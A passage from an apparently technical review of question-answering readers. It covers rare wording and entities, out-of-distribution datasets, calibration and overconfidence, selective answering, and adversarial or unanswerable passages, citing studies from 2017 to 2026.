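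Liu and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar names cause errors. They replaced the new entity in 100 questions and their passages with one from the training data. FiD gave the same answer to 73 of the questions, and some of the changed answers came from faults in the replacement process. Only three wrong answers became right. A reader can apparently treat an unknown name as a label and work from the text around it, as long as the passage contains useful information about the entity.

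### Rare wording

Testing rare wording requires a way to measure it. Godbole and Jia (2022), in *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that estimates the probability of each next word in a text. One of the datasets they divided was BoolQ, in which each example has a passage and a question with a yes-or-no answer. They scored each question by its log-likelihood given the passage *c*:

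$$s(q) = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid c, w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where *w<sub>t</sub>* is token *t* of the question. The questions with the lowest scores became the test set and the rest became the training set, with the balance of yes and no answers kept the same. In the main version, they first trained GPT-2 further on BoolQ, but never on the questions it was about to score.

Two strong relatives of BERT were slightly less accurate when tested on unlikely questions than with a random split. RoBERTa-large fell from 84.4% to 79.3%, making about a third more errors, and ELECTRA-large fell from 85.5% to 82.6%, making about a fifth more. Unlikely questions tend to be long, but the drop remained among questions of similar length, with RoBERTa-large at 78.9% and ELECTRA-large at 82.1%.

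The drop could have come from any mismatch between training and test questions, so Godbole and Jia reversed the division. ELECTRA-large, trained on the unlikely questions and tested on the likely ones, scored 85.8%, about the same as with a random division. This suggests that the unlikely questions are harder for reasons beyond an ordinary mismatch, though some may be hard for people too. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, people's accuracy also fell by up to 5 points on the unlikely examples. Godbole and Jia did not compare people's accuracy in this way for BoolQ.

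BoolQ isolates reading, since every question comes with its passage, but the models answered yes or no instead of extracting a span. The score also reflects more than wording, because a question can be unlikely if it is oddly phrased, contains a rare name, or asks something unexpected about the passage. With those reservations, rare wording appears to lower a good reader's accuracy by a few points, far less than the gaps on new combinations.

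### Rare entities

People look up a few named things far more often than the rest. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues counted 2024 visits to English Wikipedia's articles on rivers in *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026). Of some 41,000 rivers, 81 received a third of all visits. Rare things also share names more often. For example, English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers.

Two widely used tests of rare entities measure other parts of the system more than they measure the extractive reader. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) created EntityQuestions by inserting names from Wikidata, a public database of facts, into 24 question templates to make questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They tested only retrievers. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top 20 passages returned by DPR's retriever trained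 on Natural Questions and by BM25, the word-matching formula.

| Questions | DPR's retriever | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80.1% | 64.4% |
| EntityQuestions, all templates | 49.7% | 72.0% |
| "Where was [entity] born?" | 25.4% | 75.3% |
| "Who is [entity] married to?" | 35.6% | 89.7% |
| "What is the capital of [entity]?" | 77.3% | 90.6% |

DPR's retriever did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to rarity. Rare names were only part of the problem. After further training on birthplace questions about people whose names did not appear in the test, the retriever found the answer 73.9% of the time. Training on a reworded template, "What is the birthplace of [entity]?", worked equally well. The retriever could handle unfamiliar names after training on that kind of question, which resembles what Liu and colleagues found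 for FiD. However, the extra training lowered its result on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

Later retrievers closed much of this gap. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) combined DPR with a second learned retriever that imitates word matching. The combination found the answer to 74.0% of EntityQuestions, against 70.8% for BM25, though the two averages were calculated slightly differently. However, *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that retrievers still have a systematic problem with rare entities, and concludes that retrieval alone does not close the long-tail gap.

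*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 template questions about entities of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page visits. The study first tested language models without giving them passages to read. GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular entities. Larger models did better mainly on popular entities. In the least popular group, a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) scored 16%, against 15% for one with 6 billion.

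The researchers then gave each model the top passage from a retriever. This helped most with unpopular entities, enough for a model with 2.7 billion parameters to beat GPT-3 without a passage. Their figures also permit an estimate of how well GPT-3 read. Of all the questions, it got 17% right only with the passage, and another 49% wrong both with and without it. The passage contained the answer for 88% of the first group and 11% of the second. Among questions that GPT-3 could not answer from memory, the share it got right when the passage contained the answer was therefore

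$$\frac{0.17 \times 0.88}{0.17 \times 0.88 + 0.49 \times 0.11} \approx 0.74$$

GPT-3 used the passage successfully about three times in four, and most of its remaining errors were on questions for which the passage lacked the answer. This suggests that finding the right passage was a bigger obstacle than reading it, although the calculation combines popular and unpopular entities, and PopQA's questions are simpler than many real queries. A poor passage could also mislead GPT-3, which answered another 10% of questions correctly without a passage and incorrectly with one.

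### Rare kinds of question

The clearest evidence about extractive readers comes from testing them on datasets they weren't trained on. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which teams trained readers on six datasets, including SQuAD, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and were scored on twelve others, including school exams, biomedical abstracts, film plots and lecture transcripts. Every answer was a span in the passage provided, so errors could not come from retrieval or from the option to give no answer.

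| Reader | F1 on the six training datasets | F1 on the twelve new datasets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net, the winner | 84.1 | 72.5 | 11.6 |
| BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 | 14.5 |
| BERT-Base | 74.7 | 58.5 | 16.2 |

The scores for the six training datasets come from questions that the readers had not trained on, so the difference reflects the change of dataset and not just memory of particular questions. Scores on the unfamiliar datasets varied widely. BERT-Large had an F1 of 84.7 on questions made from templates about Wikipedia facts and 80.8 on the lecture transcripts, both above its average on familiar datasets. It scored 41.4 on school exams and 43.5 on DROP, a set of questions about quantities.

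Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all of this, because some datasets are harder for any reader. Fisch and colleagues partly checked its effect by training BERT-Large further on about 700 to 2,900 questions from each of six of the twelve datasets, then testing it on other questions from the same source. Its average F1 rose by 4.6 points, but before this training it had scored 19 points lower on these six than on familiar datasets. It caught up with D-Net only on the template questions, perhaps because they cover a limited number of relations. A few thousand examples can teach a reader to answer a narrow kind of question, but it needs either more data or greater ability to handle the rest.

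The readers that did best on the new datasets also did best on the training datasets. Among those with system descriptions, the top three all used XLNet, a newer network than BERT. D-Net's score also dropped less on new datasets than either BERT reader's did. Even so, the winner's F1 on new kinds of material was lower than plain BERT-Base's on familiar kinds.

Competitors in MRQA had plenty of examples from each of their six datasets. Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Question Answering in an Open World*, studied what happens when most kinds of question have few examples. They trained a model to compose answers, using 21 datasets, a few large and most cut down to a small size. Adding hints from a large language model, which brought in knowledge from outside the training questions, helped more where those questions were scarce. The hints raised the average score from 58.8 to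 67.7 on four of the small datasets, and from 59.5 to 60.8 on three of the largest.

### Rare facts in 2025 and 2026

Recent language models remember far more rare facts than GPT-3 did. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, without search, and separated storing a fact from recalling it. A model counted as storing a fact if it could supply the fact when shown the text just before it in the article. To count as recalling the fact, the model had to answer four questions about it, getting each right in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two of the questions reversed the fact, for example by asking who played their first gig at a certain club rather than where a certain band did.

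For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the figures for facts from the least and most visited fifths of the pages were:

| | Least visited pages | Most visited pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Stored facts recalled at once | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21 |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

Rare facts are mostly present in such a model but harder to retrieve, and letting the model reason before it answers closes almost half the gap. How the researchers phrased a question made no significant difference. These results are not directly comparable with GPT-3's 19% on PopQA, because the questions and the scoring differ. Even the least visited pages in the sample are Wikipedia pages, which developers are likely to favour as training text.

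In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) went beyond Wikipedia's better-known facts, taking 1,094 questions from web pages that developers normally filter out of training data. They chose facts on which sources disagree, so each question had at least two accepted answers. The three models that most often gave a complete answer, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, failed outright on only 2% to 3% of questions, but gave every documented answer only about half the time. Small models still did badly, and one with 2 billion parameters failed on 81%. The best models' failure rates are low partly because one accepted answer with no wrong ones is enough to avoid failure, and because some questions concern famous people, such as Mother Teresa's birth date.

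A model's recall also depends on whether the question names the entity. *ShadowBench* (2026) asked about entities by name and then by description, without the name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered more than 98% of direct questions about well-known entities, and direct recall among leading models was as high as 78% for niche entities in entertainment. When the name was hidden, accuracy in that niche group fell by 20.6% for GPT-5.4 and 16.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many search queries describe something without naming it, and these are therefore still hard for the strongest models in that test when they have no passage to read.

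All these tests measure memory, so they do not show whether reading has improved, but a language model's training data covers far more than an earlier reader's did. An extractive reader in 2019 was trained on perhaps a hundred thousand questions, and a query could easily differ from all of them. A language model's training data contains some trace of most facts on Wikipedia, so fewer queries are new to it. It remains weak on facts that appear in that data rarely or in a different form.

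Models also differ in how they respond on subjects they have learned little about. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) tested a DeepSeek model from March 2025 on more than 100 newly written questions about niche subjects. The model answered 75.0% correctly and 22.4% incorrectly, and declined to answer only 2.6%. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared the facts that models supplied about entities of low, middle and high popularity. GPT-5.4 supplied 34% of the expected facts about the least popular entities and 47% about the most popular, but its statements about the least popular were more often correct (69% against 62%). DeepSeek V3.2 supplied similar shares, 35% and 47%, but its statements about the least popular were less often correct (37% against 48%).

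## Why confidence stays high when accuracy falls

On unfamiliar questions, a reading model's confidence usually falls, but by less than its accuracy. One general explanation is that training keeps raising the model's probabilities after its answers are already right. Another is that training does nothing to set the model's output for inputs unlike the training examples. For BERT readers, the evidence supports the second explanation more.

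### Training past the right answer

A reader's training loss keeps falling after the reader picks the right span, until that span's probability reaches 1. One way to raise the probability is to make all the scores larger. The relevant passage in the earlier example had three spans, with scores of 6, 5 and 3. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the answer unchanged but has a large effect on its probability:

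| Scores multiplied by | Probability of the top span | Loss if the top span is right | Loss if the second span is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.952 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

If one of these two spans is always right, doubling the scores lowers the average loss whenever the top span is right more than 78% of the time. After enough training, a large network gets nearly all its training examples right, so larger scores keep lowering the loss. On new questions the network is right less often, but its scores are still large. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a model can separate all its training examples correctly. No finite set of scores then minimises the loss, and training drives the scores toward infinity.

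The loss function's expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones, as Guo and colleagues note, so the loss itself is not biased toward high confidence. But training measures the loss on examples the network has already learned. In a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that the loss on test images got worse late in training while the error rate improved from 29% to 27%, so the network was becoming more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time. Calibration error also grew as they made networks deeper or wider, though they did not claim to have shown that size was the cause.

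Temperature scaling reverses this inflation by dividing all scores by a constant. It cut the ECE of one such network from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the constant is fitted to held-out examples, which Guo and colleagues assumed came from the same distribution as the test data.

Later work weakens the link between size and overconfidence. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites a proof that logistic regression, a much simpler method, can be overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data. It also cites evidence that a network's design affects calibration more than its size does, and that some recent designs are among the best calibrated. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), current networks are typically underconfident on data like their training data.

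In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT on three classification tasks and found an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 2.5 to 2.7 percentage points on test data from the same sources as the training data. A network with about 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, had an ECE of 1.3 to 7.0 points. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes through the data, which may leave less time for the scores to grow. If BERT readers are overconfident on rare queries, excessive training is unlikely to be the whole reason.

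### Inputs unlike the training data

Su and colleagues cited *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), a study of image recognition, for the claim that neural networks make overconfident predictions. The study starts from the idea that a network's behaviour is not well defined for inputs far from its training set. Training adjusts the scores for the examples it uses, and the scores for all other inputs are a by-product. Softmax still turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

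A small network trained to recognise handwritten digits assigned most characters from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a high probability of being some digit. With a threshold strict enough to let through only 1% of the Devanagari characters, the system correctly recognised just 7.8% of the digits because it rejected nearly all the rest.

The network responded more weakly to the unfamiliar characters. The vector from which it computed its scores had an average length of 95 for digits and 32 for Devanagari. But a weaker response can still produce a high probability if the scores are large to begin with. If the leading digit is 12 points ahead of the only serious alternative on a familiar image, a third of that lead, 4 points, still gives a probability of 0.98. Training that inflates the scores also inflates them for inputs it never covered, so the two explanations can reinforce each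 other.

Dhamija and colleagues then added handwritten letters to the training data as examples of non-digits. Giving the network an extra class for letters raised the share of digits recognised at the same 1% limit from 7.8% to 75.3%. Training it instead to assign every digit the same probability when shown a letter raised the share to 95.8%. Training on letters also helped the network reject photographs of objects, but training on the photographs did not help it reject letters, which look much more like digits. In a harder test with photographs of unfamiliar objects, the best of the new methods reached only 43.3%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary training.

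A reader's null answer is like the extra class in these experiments and has the same limitation, because the unanswerable questions in the reader's training set cannot cover every query a search engine might receive.

### Questions with most of their words missing

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested a reader directly by deleting words from SQuAD questions. They used DrQA's reader and left the passages unchanged. The importance of word *x<sub>i</sub>* in question *x* was the drop in the probability of the reader's answer *y* when they removed that word:

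$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

They estimated these drops with a faster calculation, then removed unimportant words one at a time as long as the reading model returned exactly the same span. They also tried removing the words in several orders to find the shortest question that still produced that span.

One passage described how Nikola Tesla used John Jacob Astor's investment to fund his experiments in Colorado Springs. The reading model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

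Another passage stated where two football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practised before the Super Bowl. The question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The table shows some of the steps. MaxProb is the product of the start and end probabilities.

| Question | Start probability | End probability | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
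| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Without "Broncos", the question no longer showed which team it was about, yet the model's confidence rose slightly. Its confidence fell sharply only after "Where" was removed, which suggests that the model was relying more on the type of answer than on the team.

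The shortened SQuAD questions averaged 2.27 words, and the reader's confidence was only slightly lower on them than on the full questions. But in a sample of 200 questions that the reader had answered correctly, crowdworkers scored an F1 of 80.6 with the full questions and 31.7 with the shortened ones.

The test shows that confidence can stay high after the information needed to choose an answer has been removed. It does not measure calibration, because the procedure kept the reader's answer, and therefore its accuracy, the same. The shortened questions came from a deliberate search for failures, so they do not show how often ordinary queries would have this effect. Still, short and incomplete queries are common in search. *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites related work in which language models made overconfident predictions on out-of-domain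 text because it contained keywords from their training data.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the reader had trained for too long by repeating the test on versions saved after each pass through the training data. The earlier versions behaved similarly. They argue that temperature scaling would not solve the problem either, because it adjusts confidence across a whole dataset rather than for particular inputs.

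Further training that pushed the reader to spread its probability widely on the shortened questions did help. The average length of a shortened question rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words, people's F1 on them rose to 51.6, and the reader lost no accuracy on normal questions. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on questions shortened at random did not help in this way. As with the digits and letters, the reader had to train on examples close to the ones it got wrong.

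### BERT on new datasets

Desai and Durrett also tested BERT on naturally different data. For each task, they trained it on one dataset and measured its accuracy and ECE on another. The last column shows the ECE on the new dataset after temperature scaling with a constant chosen on the original one.

| Task | Accuracy, familiar data | Accuracy, new data | ECE, familiar data | ECE, new data | ECE, new data, after scaling |
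|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 90.0% | 73.5% | 2.5 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 90.3% | 87.6% | 2.7 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Which of four endings fits best? | 79.4% | 34.5% | 2.5 | 12.6 | 12.8 |

On the task with four endings, average confidence fell by at least about 30 points, while accuracy fell by 45. Average confidence cannot differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have been at least 76.9% on the familiar data and at most 47.1% on the new data. The new dataset was an extreme case because its creators designed it to exploit the weaknesses of models like BERT.

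Temperature scaling failed on that dataset because the new data needed a different constant from the familiar data. The best constant was 0.99 for the familiar data, which leaves the scores almost unchanged, and 3.61 for the new data. A developer with only familiar data could not have found the second constant. Temperature scaling also failed for a satellite-image model in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where a constant chosen on clear images left the ECE on heavily clouded ones essentially unchanged (0.400 before, 0.403 after).

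Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains the model to give the right choice a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. This cut BERT's ECE on the new endings from 12.6 to 5.7, but raised it on the familiar ones from 2.5 to 10.0. Newer networks may need less correction. *Beyond Overconfidence* reports that current networks move only slightly toward overconfidence on unfamiliar data, while older ones became extremely overconfident.

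### An extractive reader on mixed questions

Desai and Durrett's three tasks all had the model choose from a fixed list. Kamath, Jia and Liang studied the problem in an extractive reader in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020). They trained BERT on SQuAD for two passes through the data and tested it on SQuAD and five other datasets. Every question had an answer in its passage, so none of the errors came from unanswerable questions.

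The reader gave an accepted answer to 81.0% of SQuAD questions. Its accuracy was 48.4% on TriviaQA, 44.9% on HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts), 42.8% on Natural Questions, 40.5% on NewsQA (questions about news articles) and 18.0% on SearchQA (quiz questions with snippets from web searches). Adding just 2,000 SearchQA examples to the training data raised that last score to 59.8%, so unfamiliarity caused much of the difficulty there.

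MaxProb was lower on the other datasets than on SQuAD, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. When it was 0.6, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD's familiar questions and about 45% of the time on the unfamiliar questions in the other datasets. If half the answers with that score came from each group, about 62.5% would be right, so the reader would look well calibrated despite its overconfidence on unfamiliar questions.

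Kamath and colleagues built test sets of 4,000 SQuAD questions and 4,000 from one other dataset, to imitate users who only sometimes ask the kind of question the system was trained on. They measured how many questions the system could answer while keeping 80% of its answers right.

### A second model to judge the answers

To improve on MaxProb, they trained a separate model, which they called a calibrator, to predict whether the reader's answer was right. It left the answer itself unchanged. The calibrator was a random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined, and it used seven features:

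- the length of the passage
- the length of the predicted answer
- the reader's five highest probabilities, which count as five features

Its training data was 1,600 SQuAD questions that the reader had not trained on and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets. The test mixed SQuAD with a third dataset that neither model had trained on. The five available datasets allowed 20 such combinations, and the results are averages over all of them.

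| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, with the reader also trained on 2,000 questions from another dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original reader's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

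The last row follows from the reader's accuracy. Averaged over the mixtures, it answered 59.9% of questions correctly. A perfect ranking would put all of those first and then add wrong answers until they made up a fifth of the total:

$$\frac{59.9\%}{0.80} = 74.9\%$$

The calibrator closed less than a third of the gap between MaxProb and this limit. It did best when its extra training data resembled the unfamiliar test data. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web text, each helped when the other was the test data, but no dataset helped much with HotpotQA. Without a calibrator, averaging the reader's probabilities over 30 runs, each with random parts of the network switched off, gave 57.5% coverage but took 30 times as much computation.

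The reader's probabilities were the calibrator's most useful features. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 24.6% without any of them and to 51.7% without passage length. Long passages offer more wrong candidates, and typical lengths differ between datasets, so length also gives some indication of a question's source. Recognising unfamiliar questions was not enough. When a model was trained on the same features to tell SQuAD questions from others, and its output was used as the confidence, coverage was only 37.9%. The reader answered many unfamiliar questions correctly, and rejecting them all would lose those answers.

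Kamath and colleagues also report what shares of the questions answered at 80% accuracy came from SQuAD and from the other datasets. Combining those shares with the coverage figures gives the approximate proportion of each group of questions that the system answered.

| | MaxProb | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD questions answered | 59% | 76% |
| Accuracy on those answers | 92% | 89% |
| Unfamiliar questions answered | 37% | 36% |
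| Accuracy on those answers | 58% | 60% |

Nearly all the calibrator's gain came from answering more SQuAD questions. The system answered about as many unfamiliar questions as before, and roughly four in ten of those answers were still wrong. The 80% target applied to the whole mixture, so high accuracy on familiar questions offset low accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

### How much of the overconfidence was real

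The reader was underconfident on SQuAD, where it was 80% accurate at a confidence of 0.6. Kamath and colleagues traced this to the dataset, which gives one correct answer for each training question but accepts several in testing. When they accepted only one in testing too, MaxProb was well calibrated on SQuAD but still overconfident elsewhere. The scoring rules therefore explain some of the gap between 80% and 45%, but not the overconfidence on unfamiliar data.

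Strict scoring may exaggerate that overconfidence in another way. The researchers read 100 confident errors by a calibrator trained with NewsQA and tested on TriviaQA. In 62% of them, the answer was an acceptable alternative or a slightly longer or shorter version of the expected span, compared with 34% in a similar sample from HotpotQA. Both samples came from the 1,000 most overconfident errors, which would be expected to include many correct answers, so the percentages probably do not apply to all errors. They also concern the calibrator's confidence, not MaxProb.

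The researchers also read cases where the calibrator assigned low confidence to a right answer. Some of these low scores were reasonable. In 25% of the TriviaQA cases, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer. In 65% of the HotpotQA cases, the right answer was the only plausible span in the passage, so the reader could have found it without the reasoning that the question required.

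MaxProb did nearly as well as the calibrator when all the test questions came from one source, whether that was SQuAD or an unfamiliar dataset. A system could then compensate for overconfidence by raising its confidence threshold for answering. The calibrator's advantage appeared when the same threshold applied to both familiar and unfamiliar questions, as it does in web search.

*Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) was less favourable about such methods. Varshney and colleagues compared several alternatives to MaxProb on 17 datasets, including the same move from SQuAD to five other question sets. None beat MaxProb consistently and considerably, and all did worse than MaxProb on deliberately misleading test data. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only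 on familiar data and compared methods one test dataset at a time, conditions under which Kamath and colleagues also found little difference.

If a developer can obtain examples of the unfamiliar questions in advance, training the reader on them works better than training a calibrator. With the reader trained this way, MaxProb had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 16.4, against 17.9 for the calibrator, where lower is better. This approach is of limited use for long-tail queries, which are hard to collect in advance because each one is rare.

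### Unanswerable questions are a different problem

Training a reader on unanswerable questions did little to make it more cautious in tests by Kamath and colleagues, who used SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD that includes such questions. The area under the curve went from 20.5 to 20.8 with MaxProb, which is slightly worse, and from 18.5 to 18.4 with the calibrator.

Confidence was also a poor guide to whether a question had an answer. When every answer below a chosen confidence was treated as a null answer, a reader trained on the original SQuAD had an exact-match score on SQuAD 2.0 of 53.1% with MaxProb and 54.0% with the calibrator. Always giving the more common response would have scored 48.9%. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble the answerable ones, so a reader trained on them learns to check whether a familiar kind of passage supports an answer. But with a question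 from another dataset, the reader can fail to find an answer that is in the passage.

Recent work on language models also treats these as separate predictions. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether a passage contained an answer. For the unanswerable training examples, one version of each classifier used the original passage and the other used a blank. They then calibrated both versions on the same real passages.

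The classifiers trained on real passages were still better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. For Qwen, the classifier trained on real passages ranked a random answerable SQuAD question above a random unanswerable one 94.7% of the time, against 92.3% for the version trained on blanks. For Gemma, the figures were 93.4% and 90.4%. Adjusting the probabilities afterwards could not close this gap, because it does not change the order of the questions. When the researchers used the classifiers to decide which answers to withhold, training on real passages raised F1 by 4.0 points for Qwen and 1.9 for Gemma, but the system also kept more answers to unanswerable questions.

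### A calibrator for a 2026 language model

The idea of a separate model to judge answers has carried over to language models, along with the difficulty of moving it to new data. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used Qwen3-14B to answer questions from memory, without passages. They trained an added component, based on the same model, to predict whether each answer was right, using 8,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. The system showed an answer only if its estimated chance of being right was above a threshold *τ*. A right answer earned 1 − *τ* points, a wrong one lost *τ*, and abstaining earned nothing. The average score was therefore

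$$U_\tau = \text{coverage} \times (\text{accuracy of the answers shown} - \tau)$$

On new TriviaQA questions, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the trained component did better than the original model's calibrated estimate of whether its answer was right. Average coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, and the share of wrong answers among those shown fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a set of questions derived from Natural Questions, the unchanged component still beat the original model's estimate, but its average score was below zero, so a system that never answered would have scored higher. By the formula, a negative average means that at one or both thresholds the answers shown were right less often than *τ*, even though the system had estimated that each had a higher chance than *τ* of being right.

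## What irrelevant and misleading passages do to the reader

An ordinary question can also go wrong because of the passage. A retriever returns the closest matches it can find, whether or not any of them answers the query, and a reader trained mostly on good passages will often copy an answer from a bad one with high confidence. Passages can be bad in several ways:

| Fault in the passage | Query | Content of the passage | Likely answer |
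|---|---|---|---|
| Off topic | "how many episodes of corrie has there been" | The series *Clarkson* ran for ten episodes | Ten |
| On topic, without the answer | "who sang the song angel of my life" | "My Life" is a song by Billy Joel | Billy Joel |
| Contains the answer's words but doesn't support it | "Who is Donald Duck's uncle?" | Donald was Scrooge's assistant in Scrooge's stories | Scrooge |
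| Contradicts other passages | "When was the last time the Bills won their division?" | 1995 in one passage, 1936 in another | Either year |
| Outdated | The same question | 1995, in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, though the Bills won again in 2020 | 1995 |

The Donald Duck example comes from *Ranking and Sampling in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2019), which uses "noisy" only for passages that contain the right answer but don't support it, and "distracting" for similar passages without the answer. A noisy passage does little harm when a user asks the question, since "Scrooge" is right. It does more harm in training, because the reader is rewarded for an answer that the text doesn't support.

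### Sentences that nearly match the question

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested 16 published reading models by adding one misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. A program built each sentence from the question by replacing names and numbers with similar ones and some other words with their opposites. It then chose a fake answer of the right type from a fixed list and combined it with the altered question to make a statement. For example, it turned "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" into "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and rejected any sentence that contradicted the right answer.

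| Paragraph | Average F1, 16 readers | F1, people |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| With one such sentence, chosen at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| With the most damaging of up to five sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

The random-sentence test gives a fairer comparison with people, because the harsher test kept whichever version led to the worst answer and so also counted people's ordinary mistakes. When the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely went from a right answer to a wrong one, they took the wrong answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for people.

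The readers were relying on shared words. The best of them was more likely to keep its right answer when the original paragraph repeated four consecutive words of the question. It also did better on short questions, because changing one word of a short question leaves few other words for the added sentence to share with it. Grammar hardly mattered, since the average F1 of the four readers fell from 75.7 to 6.7 when the program searched for any ten words that would mislead a particular reader and added the resulting gibberish.

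Training one reader on the misleading sentences raised its F1 on the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang moved the misleading sentence to the start of the paragraph and used a different list of fake answers, the retrained reader scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 for the original reader. It had apparently learned to ignore the paragraph's last sentence and to reject the fake answers on the first list.

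These tests measured accuracy rather than confidence. They also used sentences written to mislead, so they don't show how often search results have the same effect. But a retriever that ranks passages by how well they match the query will tend to select text that shares many of the query's words, even if the text is about something else.

### Questions written to look answerable

SQuAD 2.0 built a similar difficulty into its questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions, each about a paragraph that discussed the subject and contained a plausible wrong answer but not the correct one. One paragraph mentioned the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 and a 1937 treaty on whaling that it did not name. For the question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", the plausible wrong answer was the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

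The best of three reading models, a version of Clark and Gardner's design with a no-answer option, had an F1 of 85.8 on the original SQuAD and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. On SQuAD 2.0, people scored 89.5, and a system that never answered would have scored 48.9. When models and people wrongly answered unanswerable questions, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible answer that the question's writer had marked.

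Unanswerable questions made by a program were much easier to detect than those written by crowdworkers. On the development set, the same model design scored 67.6 with the crowdworkers' questions, 83.0 when the program paired a question with another paragraph from the same article, and 89.6 when it edited questions by simple rules. A reader can therefore seem good at recognizing unanswerable questions if its test contains only crude examples.

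Readers soon improved on SQuAD 2.0. According to *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021), a BERT reader reached 83% after training on unanswerable questions generated by another model. By January 2021 several models had passed the human score. However, in tests by Kamath and colleagues, training on SQuAD 2.0 did not make a reader more cautious on unfamiliar questions.

Tran, Do and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, tested whether training on unanswerable questions protects reading models from misleading sentences. They trained three models on each version of SQuAD and added sentences like Jia and Liang's to paragraphs that contained the answer. The columns for changed answers give shares of all questions.

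| Reader and training data | F1, original | F1, sentence added | Right answer became wrong | Right answer became null | F1, sentence added, null answer disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 28.7% | n/a | 63.8 |
| BERT, SQuAD 2.0 | 78.4 | 55.2 | 10.9% | 14.7% | 69.6 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 70.5 | 24.5% | n/a | 70.5 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD 2.0 | 84.8 | 58.0 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 75.1 |
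| SpanBERT, SQuAD 1.1 | 91.5 | 68.6 | 26.7% | n/a | 68.6 |
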